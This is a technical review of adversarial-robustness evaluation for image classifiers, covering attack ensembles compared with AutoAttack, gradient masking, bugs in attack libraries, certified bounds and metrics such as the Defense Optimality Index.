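Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 other models, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. Average optimality on these models was always within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the 17 used to build the ensembles. In ℓ0, for which AutoAttack has no standard version, the largest ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8%.

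The next table compares the largest ensembles with AutoAttack. The last two columns count the held-out models on which the ensemble did at least as well:

| Norm | AutoAttack, average optimality | Ensemble, average optimality | Optimality over the curve | Robust accuracy at the reference budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
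| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

In ℓ2, the ensembles broke more images than AutoAttack at the reference budget on 12 of the 13 models and tied on the other. The gain averaged 1.5 percentage points overall, 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on ImageNet. One ImageNet model's robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. These counts come from adversarial examples that fool the same model on the same images, so they don't depend on the method used to draw the curve.

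At the reference ℓ∞ budget, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the ensemble on eight of the 13 models, tied on four and gave a higher one on the remaining model. One of the ties was on a model that both attacks broke completely. AutoAttack's average lead was only 0.2 points, or two images in 1,000, and its largest was 0.9 points. An evaluator who needs only the accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget has no reason to replace AutoAttack with these ensembles.

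Over the whole curve, even the smallest ensemble, with 4,000 queries, matched or exceeded AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of the 13 models in ℓ2 and on eight in ℓ1.

### Does the scoring favour the ensembles?

In ℓ∞, the ensembles beat AutoAttack on most models when the score covers the whole curve, but lose to it on most models at the reference budget. The ensembles may be better at other budgets, or the difference could come from the straight lines connecting the ten points of AutoAttack's curve. Where the true curve flattens as ε grows, these lines lie above it, which overstates the area under the curve and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

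An invented curve shows how much this can matter. Suppose the frontier is ρ(ε) = 0.9(1 − ε/ε₀)², which starts steep and flattens towards zero. Its area is 0.3ε₀. Suppose AutoAttack matches it exactly, and an evaluator runs AutoAttack at the nine budgets where the curve has lost 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its starting height. Joining these points and the two ends with straight lines gives an area of about 0.3055ε₀. AutoAttack's optimality is then

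(0.9 − 0.3055) ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) = 99.1%,

although it should be 100%. More than four fifths of the error comes from the last stretch, between the ninth budget and ε₀, where a few very robust images can make the curve long and flat. An extra point at the reference budget would reduce the error only slightly if it fell elsewhere on the curve.

An error of this size would be nearly as large as the ensembles' average lead in ℓ1 and more than twice their lead in ℓ∞. It can't be this large for every model, since AutoAttack scores 99.99% on one model in ℓ2. Where a curve gets steeper as ε grows, joining the points with straight lines underestimates its area, which favors AutoAttack. A fairer test would measure the ensemble's robust accuracy at the same ten budgets and compare the accuracies directly or join both sets of points the same way. Until someone does this, the ℓ∞ count of 10 out of 13 is weak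 evidence that the ensembles give a better curve. The ℓ2 result doesn't have this problem, because the measured accuracies at the reference budget agree with it.

The frontier also comes only from the ensembles' own pool, so it doesn't change if AutoAttack finds an adversarial example that every attack in the pool misses. This makes both the ensembles' and AutoAttack's scores too high, because they have the same denominator. On any one model, the attack with the smaller area has the higher score whatever the frontier is, apart from small effects of a change in ε₀. The choice of pool therefore can't explain why the ensembles beat AutoAttack, but it does mean that 99.6% measures closeness to the frontier of seven attacks rather than to the true curve.

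For computing a curve, APGD with a search over ε is a stronger baseline than AutoAttack. It ranks first in ℓ∞ in AttackBench and returns a distance for every image, so its curve doesn't need straight lines drawn between tested budgets. Scionis and colleagues compare their ensembles with AutoAttack but not with this attack, and it is unknown whether APGDmin improves on it.

Nine of the 13 held-out models come from the same paper or research group as one of the models used to build the ensembles, so the held-out set is not fully independent. The only held-out ImageNet model with no such connection has the lowest optimality of all 30 models in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Its scores are still between 98.3% and 99.1%, so the ensembles seem to work on new models of a broadly similar kind, though a defence built on a different principle would be a harder test.

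### The distance from the frontier to the true curve

A frontier can be too high even if it combines many attacks, because all of them may miss the same adversarial examples. Researchers can measure this error only on networks small enough for exact methods. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used formal verification, which can prove that no smaller perturbation works, on a small MNIST network. The Carlini–Wagner attack came within 12% of the true minimal distances. Marro and Lombardi tested a pool of seven attacks on small networks and found average errors of 2% to 5%. The pool's distances also predicted the exact ones with an average R² above 0.99. This suggests that the errors on those networks were fairly regular, so someone with exact distances for a sample of images could correct the attack distances for the rest.

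Errors of a few percent are large compared with the differences between the best attacks. If every distance on the frontier in the invented example were 3% too long, an attack that matched the frontier would score 100% against it but only about 98.5% against the true curve. That 1.5-point gap is about four times the ensembles' average lead over AutoAttack in ℓ∞. The errors could be smaller or larger for large networks, since nobody can compute their exact distances.

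The error could be much larger for a defence that hides its gradients, because all seven attacks in the pool of Scionis and colleagues use gradients. If all seven failed on the same images, the frontier would be far too high and the ensemble could still score close to 100%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool doesn't evaluate such defences faithfully. They suggest adding attacks that don't use gradients, which the method allows because it needs only a distance for each image.

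## Failures that make a model look robust

An image counts as robust whenever the attack fails on it, whatever the reason. A defence that hides its gradients can therefore look strong against a whole pool of attacks, as can a weak model tested with faulty software. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on defences for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, reports that Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one conference and found that seven owed their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients. It also reports that Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen more. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) points out that those thirteen appeared after Carlini and colleagues had published guidelines for avoiding such mistakes. It proposes six automatic indicators, each of which detects one known kind of failure.

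### Gradients that vanish

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients don't help an attack find adversarial examples that exist. In the simplest form, very large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. This is why PGD failed on a CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and co-authors, a network with 93.5% clean accuracy that Croce and Hein used to test FAB. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 90.2% under PGD and 0.3% under FAB. Larger steps helped PGD only after Croce and Hein rescaled the logits, and robust accuracy then fell to 2.5%. Pang and co-authors knew that cross-entropy worked badly on their network, so they ran PGD with their own loss. They reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%, which was still 31 points above FAB's result.

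A robust accuracy close to clean accuracy is one warning sign, and a gradient full of zeros is another. On a defence by Atzmon and co-authors, Croce and Hein found that the gradient was zero for almost every colour value. APGD on cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 79.67%, close to the clean accuracy of 81.30%, while targeted APGD on the DLR loss left 41.16%. To catch such cases, the first indicator of Pintor and colleagues checks the gradients for a small random set of images before the attack, and raises an alarm if any gradient has zero length or its computation returns an error. It would miss a network where a few gradient entries are not rounded to zero, so the share of zeros is worth checking too.

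*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same failure in networks that read paper ballots. It traces the failure to limited floating-point precision, since the trained models often gave one of their two classes a probability of exactly 1. Two of the networks returned zero gradients. On a third, robust accuracy under APGD didn't decrease monotonically as ε grew, which is impossible for a true robustness curve. The remedy was a modified DLR loss, because the standard one divides by a difference that involves the third-largest logit, which a two-class model doesn't have.

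A rise anywhere in the curve is a useful warning that the attack has failed, but some ways of computing the curve hide it. If an evaluator counts every success at a small budget as a success at larger ones, the merged curve can't rise, so the evaluator needs to check the separate runs first. Minimum-norm attacks never produce this warning, because a curve computed from a list of distances can't rise.

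### Gradients that mislead

FAB can also fail, for example on a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and co-authors in which each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the logits jump. The gradient at one point therefore gives little information about the logits a short distance away, so FAB's linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is useless.

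Xiao and co-authors reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% for their model at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, but the four attacks in AutoAttack together reduced it to 18.50%. Individually, FAB didn't break a single image, leaving robust accuracy equal to the clean accuracy of 79.28%. APGD left 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% in its targeted form, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 20.44%. Even AutoAttack's figure was much too high, because when Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts instead of 5,000 queries and one restart, robust accuracy was 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

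In their 2020 tests, every part of AutoAttack had a worst case. The table gives its largest distance from the best single attack on the same model:

| Attack | Largest gap | Robust accuracies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 89 points | 89.48% against 0% |
| Targeted FAB | 59 points | 79.28% against 20.44% |
| Square Attack | 70 points | 71.43% against 0.53% |
| Targeted APGD | under 12 points | 32.34% against 20.44% |

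The figure for Square Attack seems to leave out the models in the paper's appendix. On one of those models, Square Attack left 88.55% accuracy, while targeted APGD left 0.01%. An evaluator who runs only one of these attacks, even the most consistent one, cannot tell from its result whether the model is one on which that attack fails.

PGD's behaviour with different step sizes can also reveal misleading gradients. When Croce and Hein ran both PGD and APGD on the logit difference or the DLR loss, PGD beat APGD by more than a point only on models where the largest step size, 2ε, worked best. On most other models, that step size did much worse than smaller ones. They suggest that on these defences PGD with huge steps acts as an informed random search, which handles an irregular loss better than careful gradient ascent does.

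Masking can also begin only at larger budgets. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, to try to remove the perturbation. One defence lost its robust accuracy under adaptive attacks, while another, which produces more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little. Against the second defence, PGD with the true gradients was usually the best attack or a close second, so the gradients were informative. But at 16/255, an attack that took its gradients from a substitute network sometimes did better. An attack that passes every check at 8/255 may therefore still overestimate robustness at larger budgets, so the checks need repeating at two or three budgets.

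### Models with random components

A randomised defence adds noise to the image or to the network's internal values on every pass, so an image near the decision boundary can get different labels on different passes. Suppose the noise changes the wrong class's lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The network then returns the true label on about 46% of passes if the wrong class leads by 0.1 on average, and on about 2% if the average lead is 2.

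FAB looks for points where the wrong class barely outscores the correct one, which is why AutoAttack leaves it out when testing randomised models. On one such CIFAR-10 classifier, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 63.07% with FAB and 11.69% with APGD on cross-entropy. The random component had little influence here, and APGD examples computed on a related version of the model without averaging over noise still worked. FAB's examples still did badly.

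DDN, FMN and the other minimum-norm attacks search for examples close to the decision boundary. Biggio and Roli's objection to barely successful examples is stronger for randomised defences, because the model changes on every pass and an example that barely succeeds on one pass may fail on the next.

One remedy is to average several gradients. AutoAttack averages 20, which shrinks the random part by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The finished adversarial examples also need repeated testing. Croce and Hein classified each example five times and, for each image, kept the one misclassified most often. In seven of their nine tests of randomised defences, robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure.

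A second remedy is a confidence margin. The attack counts an example as a success only if the wrong class leads by at least a chosen amount, such as 2 in the example above. A minimum-norm attack can also use this condition, but the distances become longer because the image has to move past the boundary, so the margin has to be reported with the curve. Maximising cross-entropy has a similar effect without an explicit margin, because the attack keeps pushing towards confident mistakes. That is probably why APGD with this loss was the strongest attack on the randomised models, although it was so unreliable on the others.

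The evaluator also has to decide what "robust" means for a model whose predictions vary between passes. If an image gets the right label on three passes out of five, the evaluator could count it as 60% robust, or as broken because an attacker who can try several times will succeed. The two conventions give different curves for the same model and examples.

Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the noise at one value to test whether it is stopping an attack. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually reintroduce the randomness and watch the success rate fall. Pintor and colleagues' indicator for unstable losses checks the loss at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the image. It flags a problem if the loss at those points differs from the loss at the image by 10% or more on average.

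Averaging works only against noise. If a defence rotates an attack's estimated direction by the same angle every time, the mean of 2,000 estimates is as wrong as a single one. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence of this type, aimed at attackers who see only the model's class scores. The defence held up better than two earlier ones against the stronger of two adaptive attacks, one of which used averaging. The measurements fit the explanation that the displaced direction persists during the attack, though the paper acknowledges that they don't establish it as the cause. If such a defence alters only the model's output scores, an evaluator with full access can attack the unaltered scores instead.

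### Errors in attack software

Two implementations of the same attack can produce very different curves. In AttackBench, the original code for APGD under ℓ1 reaches an average optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the ART library's version reaches about 26%. On the adversarially trained network with augmented data, the original scores 97% and ART's version 3%. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to ART's default of five restarts per budget, which uses up the queries too soon, whereas the original code runs the attack once. The algorithm itself may be sound, and ART's version might do much better without the query limit.

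Their tables include a similar case for FMN under ℓ2. On the same network, the original code scores 96.4% and the Foolbox library's version scores 48.0%. Both found an adversarial example for every image, so an evaluator who looked only at the success rate would miss the difference.

On ImageNet, APGD's original code had an ℓ∞ optimality of only 39.1%, against 97.0% for the version in the AdvLib library. Cinà and colleagues note that the original uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss. The loss alone seems unlikely to explain the 58-point gap, because on the ImageNet model that Croce and Hein tested at 4/255, APGD left 31.0% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 32.0% with the untargeted DLR loss. Some other difference in the code or its settings probably contributes.

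Another error is discarding adversarial examples that the attack has already found. An attack may cross the decision boundary at iteration 40, cross back by iteration 100, and return the last image, which the classifier labels correctly. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Their survey dates from 2021, so users should test the version they have installed. The error has occurred if the classifier labels the returned image correctly but mislabels an earlier image from the same run. A wrapper like AttackBench's fixes this by keeping the best image. For a fixed-budget attack, that is the adversarial example with the most extreme loss, and for a robustness curve it is the one closest to the original.

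When AutoAttack finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image. This is harmless when the evaluator only counts successes on the model under attack. But an evaluator who passes the returned images to a second model, to see whether the attack transfers, will be testing that model partly on unaltered images.

Crashes are easier to notice. Cinà and colleagues report that DeepFool in Torchattacks can fail on a whole batch because of one image's label, and that Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashes during its projection step. Dropping the affected batches is risky because the remaining images may not be a fair sample.

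The best way to guard against these failures is to test the attack first on a model with known results. A user can run the installed version of the attack on one of AttackBench's networks and compare the distances it finds with AttackBench's stored distances, image by image. Carlini and colleagues also suggest attacking a defence that others have already broken, or a deliberately weak model. If the attack fails on either of these, the problem is in the attack.

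### Checks on the finished curve

With no limit on the perturbation, an attack can turn any image into one from another class, so the curve must eventually reach zero. If it levels off at 12%, the attack has failed on 12% of the images. Pintor and colleagues also use this as an indicator by running the attack without a budget on a few images. Any failure suggests that the search gets stuck in flat regions or poor local minima. The remedy is a different loss, but choosing one is hard to automate. Distances between images in the dataset also limit how high a correct curve can be. Carlini and colleagues note that on MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar one with another label is less than 9, so a curve still above 50% at a distance of 9 must be wrong.

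A robustness curve can fall to zero and still overstate a model's robustness. Cinà and colleagues ran FAB with no limit on ε against the defence by Xiao and co-authors, and AdvLib's version fooled the network on 99.9% of the images. Nearly all the perturbations were far larger than necessary, so the attack's optimality under ℓ∞ was 0.6% and the curve was too high at almost every ε before it reached zero.

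The second check is whether the curve changes when the attack runs longer. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations. If the attack then breaks more images, or finds clearly smaller perturbations, it hadn't converged. Two of the defences that were later broken had been tested with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. Carlini and colleagues also cite a case in which white-box gradient descent needed a million iterations.

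An indicator can check convergence from a single run by recording the best loss so far at each iteration. If at least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten iterations, the attack was still making progress, and the evaluator should extend the run or change the step size. For example, if the best loss falls by 2.5 over the whole run and by 0.05 in the last ten iterations, those iterations account for 2% of the improvement.

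A model with masked gradients can easily pass this check. On the network by Pang and co-authors, PGD on cross-entropy has no usable gradient at any iteration, so doubling the number of iterations changes nothing. A stable result shows only that this attack will find no more adversarial examples, and others may still exist.

The third check compares gradient-based attacks with gradient-free ones. Gradient-based attacks have full access to the model, so they should break more images. Carlini and colleagues treat it as strong evidence of gradient masking if they break fewer. They also advise comparing the attacks image by image, since the gradient-free attack should break very few images that the gradient-based attack doesn't.

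When Square Attack leaves a lower robust accuracy than gradient attacks do, the gradient attacks have missed some adversarial examples, but the model may still be robust. On eight of the nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack left a lower robust accuracy than any of the gradient attacks, and on the ninth it tied with the best. Most of the robustness of one of those eight models has been mathematically proven, and on that model the gradient attacks missed only a few images.

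Gradient-free attacks vary in strength. Score-based attacks such as Square Attack use the class scores, so a defence that distorts the scores can mislead them. Hard-label attacks use only the predicted class, which leaves less to distort, but they are slower. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, prove that one common type, which flips the signs of groups of pixel changes and keeps the flips that help, approaches the fast gradient sign method as the number of queries grows. That single-step method is among the weakest gradient attacks, so a good iterative gradient attack should clearly beat this type of hard-label attack. Even a tie is reason to suspect that the gradient attack is failing.

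Random sampling is the crudest way to check the main attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on about a hundred images. The main attack needs work if sampling breaks an image it missed, but the evaluator learns little if sampling finds nothing. By the formula of Liu and colleagues, it takes about 15 trillion random sign patterns on a CIFAR-10 image to have an even chance of drawing one that is only slightly aligned with the gradient (a cosine of 0.1).

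Adversarial examples made for a different model are another check, because they don't depend on the defended model's gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend making them on a network as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same network without the defence. These examples should succeed less often than a direct attack.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

None of these checks replaces an adaptive attack, which is designed for the specific defence being tested. Developers tuned existing attacks and their default settings against older defences, so the failure of these attacks on a new defence is weak evidence of robustness. Designing an adaptive attack starts with identifying which part of the defence stops the ordinary attack and how an attacker could get around it.

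Some defences compress the image as a JPEG file before classifying it. Compression rounds values, and rounding has no useful gradient, so one published evaluation removed the compression step, attacked the rest of the network and then tested the resulting images on the complete model. The attack never took the compression into account, so its failure was weak evidence of robustness. Pintor and colleagues flag this problem whenever an example fools the network without compression but not the complete model.

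A better method is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It runs the awkward component as it is in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the component returns nearly the same image it receives, as light compression or denoising does, the approximation can pass the gradient through unchanged. The attack then optimises against the complete defence, although its gradient is only approximate.

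*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of recent work on robustness testing, shows that these problems persist. Some newer defences clean the image with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps. Kassis and co-authors found that the usual attack code computes incorrect gradients through those steps, and wrote a tool that computes them correctly. Networks trained with TRADES can also look more robust than they are, because some TRADES training settings cause gradient masking. According to *Auto-ART*, no single procedure yet handles deterministic models, randomised models and newer kinds of system.

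Deciding whether an attack is adaptive still takes judgement. Pintor and colleagues can detect when an attack fails to transfer from a substitute to the real model, but someone still has to work out a better loss or approximation by hand. They warn that a stronger attack may exist even if the test raises no alarms. Carlini and colleagues similarly describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect the common mistakes to change over time. They ask authors to publish their code and trained models, partly because attacking a defence without them is laborious. When Athalye and colleagues tested the defences from that conference, they spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them.

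### Bounds from below

Attacks can only lower the estimated curve towards the true one. Verification instead proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an image. The share of images with such a proof, called the verified accuracy, is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Exact verification settles every case but is feasible only for small networks. Certification methods are faster because they calculate a conservative bound, so they may fail to certify some robust images.

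A small example shows how certification works. An image has two values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2. The network computes a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), and the true class's lead is 2a − b. At the original image, a is 0.4, b is 0.3 and the lead is 0.5. If each value may change by up to ε, a is at least 0.4 − 2ε and b is at most 0.3 + 2ε. The lead is therefore at least

2(0.4 − 2ε) − (0.3 + 2ε) = 0.5 − 6ε,

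which is positive for every ε below 0.083. No attack within that distance can succeed, whatever the gradients look like.

The true minimal distance is 0.125, because near this image the lead equals x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5, which falls by at most 4ε. The certified distance is smaller because it combines the lowest a with the highest b, although the lowest a requires a small x₁ and the highest b a large one. If an attack returned 0.13 for this image, the evaluator would know that the image is robust up to 0.083 and broken from 0.13, but not which budgets in between break it. Over a whole test set, certified distances give a curve below the true one, and attack distances give a curve above it.

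Verified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very close. For an MNIST network trained to be easy to certify, Croce and Hein report a verified accuracy of 93.32% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. The true robust accuracy lies between them, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 64 of the 10,000 test images, a limit that attacks alone could not establish. The accuracy under attack originally published for this network was 96.38%, at least 2.4 points too high. Run alone, FAB gives 96.84%, targeted APGD 94.88%, and Square Attack 93.97%.

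Such narrow gaps are rare because the methods generally need a network designed for them. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified networks were not competitive with adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 at large perturbations. An evaluator may have to choose between a model with a modest guarantee and one with a much higher robust accuracy that has been tested only with attacks. Carlini and colleagues note that even an exact proof covers only the images in the test set and guarantees nothing about other images.

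## Reading, comparing and reporting curves

Once the attack results have passed the usual checks, the evaluator has one distance per image and the curve these distances form. Readers usually want a shorter summary. In the ten-image example, clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy at 8/255 is 40%, the median distance is 5.75/255 (halfway between the two middle distances), and the curve reaches zero at 15.5/255.

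### What each number leaves out

Clean accuracy is the starting point of the curve, but it doesn't show how fast the curve falls. Every report should still include it, because a defence can do more harm than good by lowering it. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are unlikely and their consequences mild, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

Robust accuracy at one budget doesn't show how easily the broken images broke. In the example, robust accuracy at 8/255 would still be 40% if the five images broken within that budget all had distances of 0.1/255. Jung and Szyller (2026) make this objection to fixed-budget results in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. The low end of a robustness curve shows the test images that are easiest to break, but a model may have weaker spots that no test image is near.

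Jung and Szyller look for such spots by giving a few training images the wrong label, training the model with its usual defence, and then searching for a small change that brings back the original label. They choose images that a reference model places close to a decision boundary. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with 1% of the training images relabelled, the search succeeded at 8/255 on 91.10% of the relabelled images that the network had learned, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 36.82%. A nearby boundary is to be expected for these images, because the network had to learn labels that contradict those of similar images. The result is therefore little evidence of how many correctly labelled images are equally vulnerable.

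The median distance is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. Outliers have little effect on it, which is why Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, used it to score the models in their competition. For each image they took the smallest ℓ2 distance found by the five best attacks, or a conservative upper bound if all five failed. The choice of bound would affect a mean, but it doesn't affect the median as long as the attacks fail on fewer than half of the images. If they fail on more than half, the median can be infinite, as *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes.

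The median depends only on the middle of the list, so it can stay the same when other distances change. If the distances of 1.2, 2.5 and 3.9 in the example all fell to 0.1, robust accuracy at 2/255 would drop from 80% to 60%, but the median would stay at 5.75/255. The median also depends on whether mislabelled images are included. Leaving out the one at distance 0 raises it to 6.4/255.

The tail shows what happens to the last few images at large budgets. It's the least reliable part of the curve because it depends on so few images and because a failed attack there looks the same as a very robust image. It may also lie at budgets where it's no longer desirable for the label to stay the same. Carlini and colleagues observe that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2, or 51/255, makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* reports that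 the closest two CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 3.61 apart in ℓ2 and about 131 apart in ℓ1. At half those distances, about 1.8 and 65, no classifier can be robust on both images.

### The area under the curve

The area under the curve, the basis of attack optimality, can also summarise a model. It equals the mean distance. In a test set of n images, an image at distance d adds 1/n to the height of the curve at every budget below d and nothing beyond. It therefore contributes a strip of area d/n. Adding up the strips gives

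∫ ρ(ε) dε = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n, with ε running from zero to infinity.

The ten distances add up to 64.6, so the area is 6.46/255.

If the integral stops at an upper limit E, every distance above E counts as E. The area for the ten images is 3.16/255 with a limit of 4/255, 5.11/255 with a limit of 8/255, and 6.11/255 with a limit of 12/255. Areas reported with different limits are different quantities, even for the same model and attack.

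One image can change which classifier has the larger full area. If the most robust of the ten images had a distance of 60/255 instead of 15.5/255, the first classifier's area would rise from 6.46/255 to 10.91/255, although its curve would be the same at every budget below 15.5/255. The second classifier from the start of the report, with one distance of 0, five of 7.9/255 and four of 8.1/255, has a full area of 7.19/255. This is smaller than the altered first classifier's, but the second classifier has the larger area for any upper budget limit below 22.8/255.

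In the extreme case, a classifier that always predicts "cat" has an infinite area under its robustness curve. It labels 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and no perturbation changes its prediction, so its curve stays at 10% for every perturbation size.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for the average certified radius. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. The larger the share of copies that agree, the larger the certified radius, within which the label provably can't change. Raising that share from 99% to 99.9% on one image adds about as much radius as raising it from zero to 76% on another. A model's average radius can therefore rise because more copies agree on easy images, even as its accuracy on hard images falls.

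Researchers had apparently been doing this unintentionally. Sun and colleagues found that, on hard images, the leading training methods did worse than plain training with noise. They then reached the best average radius on CIFAR-10 with a method that deliberately discards hard images during training. The steep growth in radius is specific to randomised smoothing, but attack distances have the same underlying problem, because an extra 10/255 raises the average as much on an already robust image as on a fragile one. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting a distribution over images instead, which for attacks is the robustness curve.

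The choice of summary matters less when all the distances are similar. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), the distances varied so little that their mean was close to the budget at which robust accuracy is 50%.

*Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) measures only the area above the accuracy of a naive classifier, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. This adjustment gives the "cat" classifier an area of zero and makes the measure less sensitive to the curve's tail. In the ten-image example, the adjusted area is 4.91/255 whether the last image has a distance of 15.5/255 or 60/255, because the curve has already fallen to 10% at 12/255.

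Cinà and colleagues warn that areas from models with different clean accuracies aren't directly comparable. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) adjusts for clean accuracy by dividing each curve by it, but this can give a worse model a higher score. Suppose a new classifier mislabels the images at 1.2, 2.5 and 3.9 before any attack and matches the old one on the rest. Its area falls to 5.70/255 and its clean accuracy to 60%. Dividing gives 9.5/255, compared with 7.2/255 for the old classifier, although the new one isn't better on any image. For choosing between models, it seems safer to leave the area undivided and report clean accuracy beside it.

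### The Defense Optimality Index

In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues proposed the Defense Optimality Index (DOI), which scores a model by its area relative to the best that a set of models achieves. They first run the same attack ensemble on every model. For each image, they then keep the largest distance that any of the models reached. The curve of these largest distances is the defence frontier. It describes an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. The index is

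DOI = (area under the model's curve) ÷ (area under the defence frontier).

Both integrals run to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. No model's curve extends past that point, so the limit cuts nothing off, and each area is simply a mean distance. The following invented example has four images, with distances in units of 1/255:

| Image | Model A | Model B | Frontier of A and B | Model C | Frontier of all three |
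|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Mean | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

With only A and B in the set, A scores 83% and B scores 67%. Adding model C lowers A to 62.5% and B to 50%, though neither model has changed. A still ranks above B because every score has the same denominator. For one norm and one set of images, the index ranks models in the same order as their mean distances, and the frontier affects only the scale. Scionis and colleagues have released a fixed reference set of models so that scores for new defences share a scale.

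Like the mean, the index is also sensitive to a single large distance. Model C ranks first with 75% because of its distance of 18 on one image, although A has higher robust accuracy than C at every budget from 2 to just below 6.

A model's score can rise when attacks get more queries, even though extra queries can only shorten its distances. One CIFAR-10 model's ℓ0 score rose from 60.8% with 4,000 queries per image to 64.6% with 12,000, because the frontier shrank by a larger proportion than the model's distances did. Scores from different query budgets therefore shouldn't be compared. In the other norms the effect was small, and six of the eight rankings (four norms on two data sets) were identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

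The rankings differ far more between norms. The CIFAR-10 model that Scionis and colleagues label C6, trained for ℓ∞, ranks first of 20 in ℓ∞ with a score of 87.7%, but 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. Choosing a model by the ℓ∞ ranking alone would therefore mean choosing one from the bottom half of the other three. The ImageNet rankings agree better, perhaps because all ten of those models were trained for ℓ∞. The model that ranks first in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 ranks third in ℓ∞.

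### Whether the index avoids choosing a budget

Scionis and colleagues present the index as a ranking that needs no reference ε. It avoids choosing one budget by weighting all budgets equally. Up to a constant factor, the area is the expected robust accuracy against an attacker whose budget is drawn uniformly between zero and the end of the frontier. The range from 8/255 to 16/255 therefore counts as much as the range from 0 to 8/255, and any budgets large enough to make the image unrecognisable count too.

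Different weights can change the ranking. If an evaluator averages robust accuracy at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the four-image example, models A and B both get 56%, and model C falls from first place to last with 44%.

Something similar happens with real models. At 8/255, C6 has a robust accuracy of 66.7%, behind two others at 67.9% and 67.8%, but its index is about four points higher than theirs. C6 must be ahead at other budgets, probably larger ones, since most of the horizontal axis lies beyond 8/255. Whether it's the best of the three depends on whether attackers will use those budgets. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) makes the same criticism of an earlier area measure, which ignores how people plan to use the model. Scionis and colleagues themselves advise considering which part of the curve matters for the application.

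An evaluator who knows the plausible range of budgets can average over it alone. If the attacker's budget is equally likely to be anywhere from 2/255 to 8/255, the expected robust accuracy in the ten-image example is the area under the curve between those budgets divided by the width of the range, or (5.11 − 1.72) ÷ 6 = 56.5%. This is still a choice of weights, but readers can see it and disagree with it.

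### Rejecting a candidate early

The nested ensembles of Scionis and colleagues let a team reject a clearly worse defence early. The team attacks the candidate with the 4,000-query ensemble, on the same images and in the same norm, and compares the result with the current defence's curve from 12,000 queries. If the candidate's curve is lower throughout, the team rejects the candidate without running the remaining 8,000 queries per image, which could only lower the curve further. If the curves touch or cross, the team continues the run. In Scionis and colleagues' example, the candidate has a robust accuracy of 36.0% at 8/255 after 4,000 queries, and the current defence, C6, has 66.7% after 12,000.

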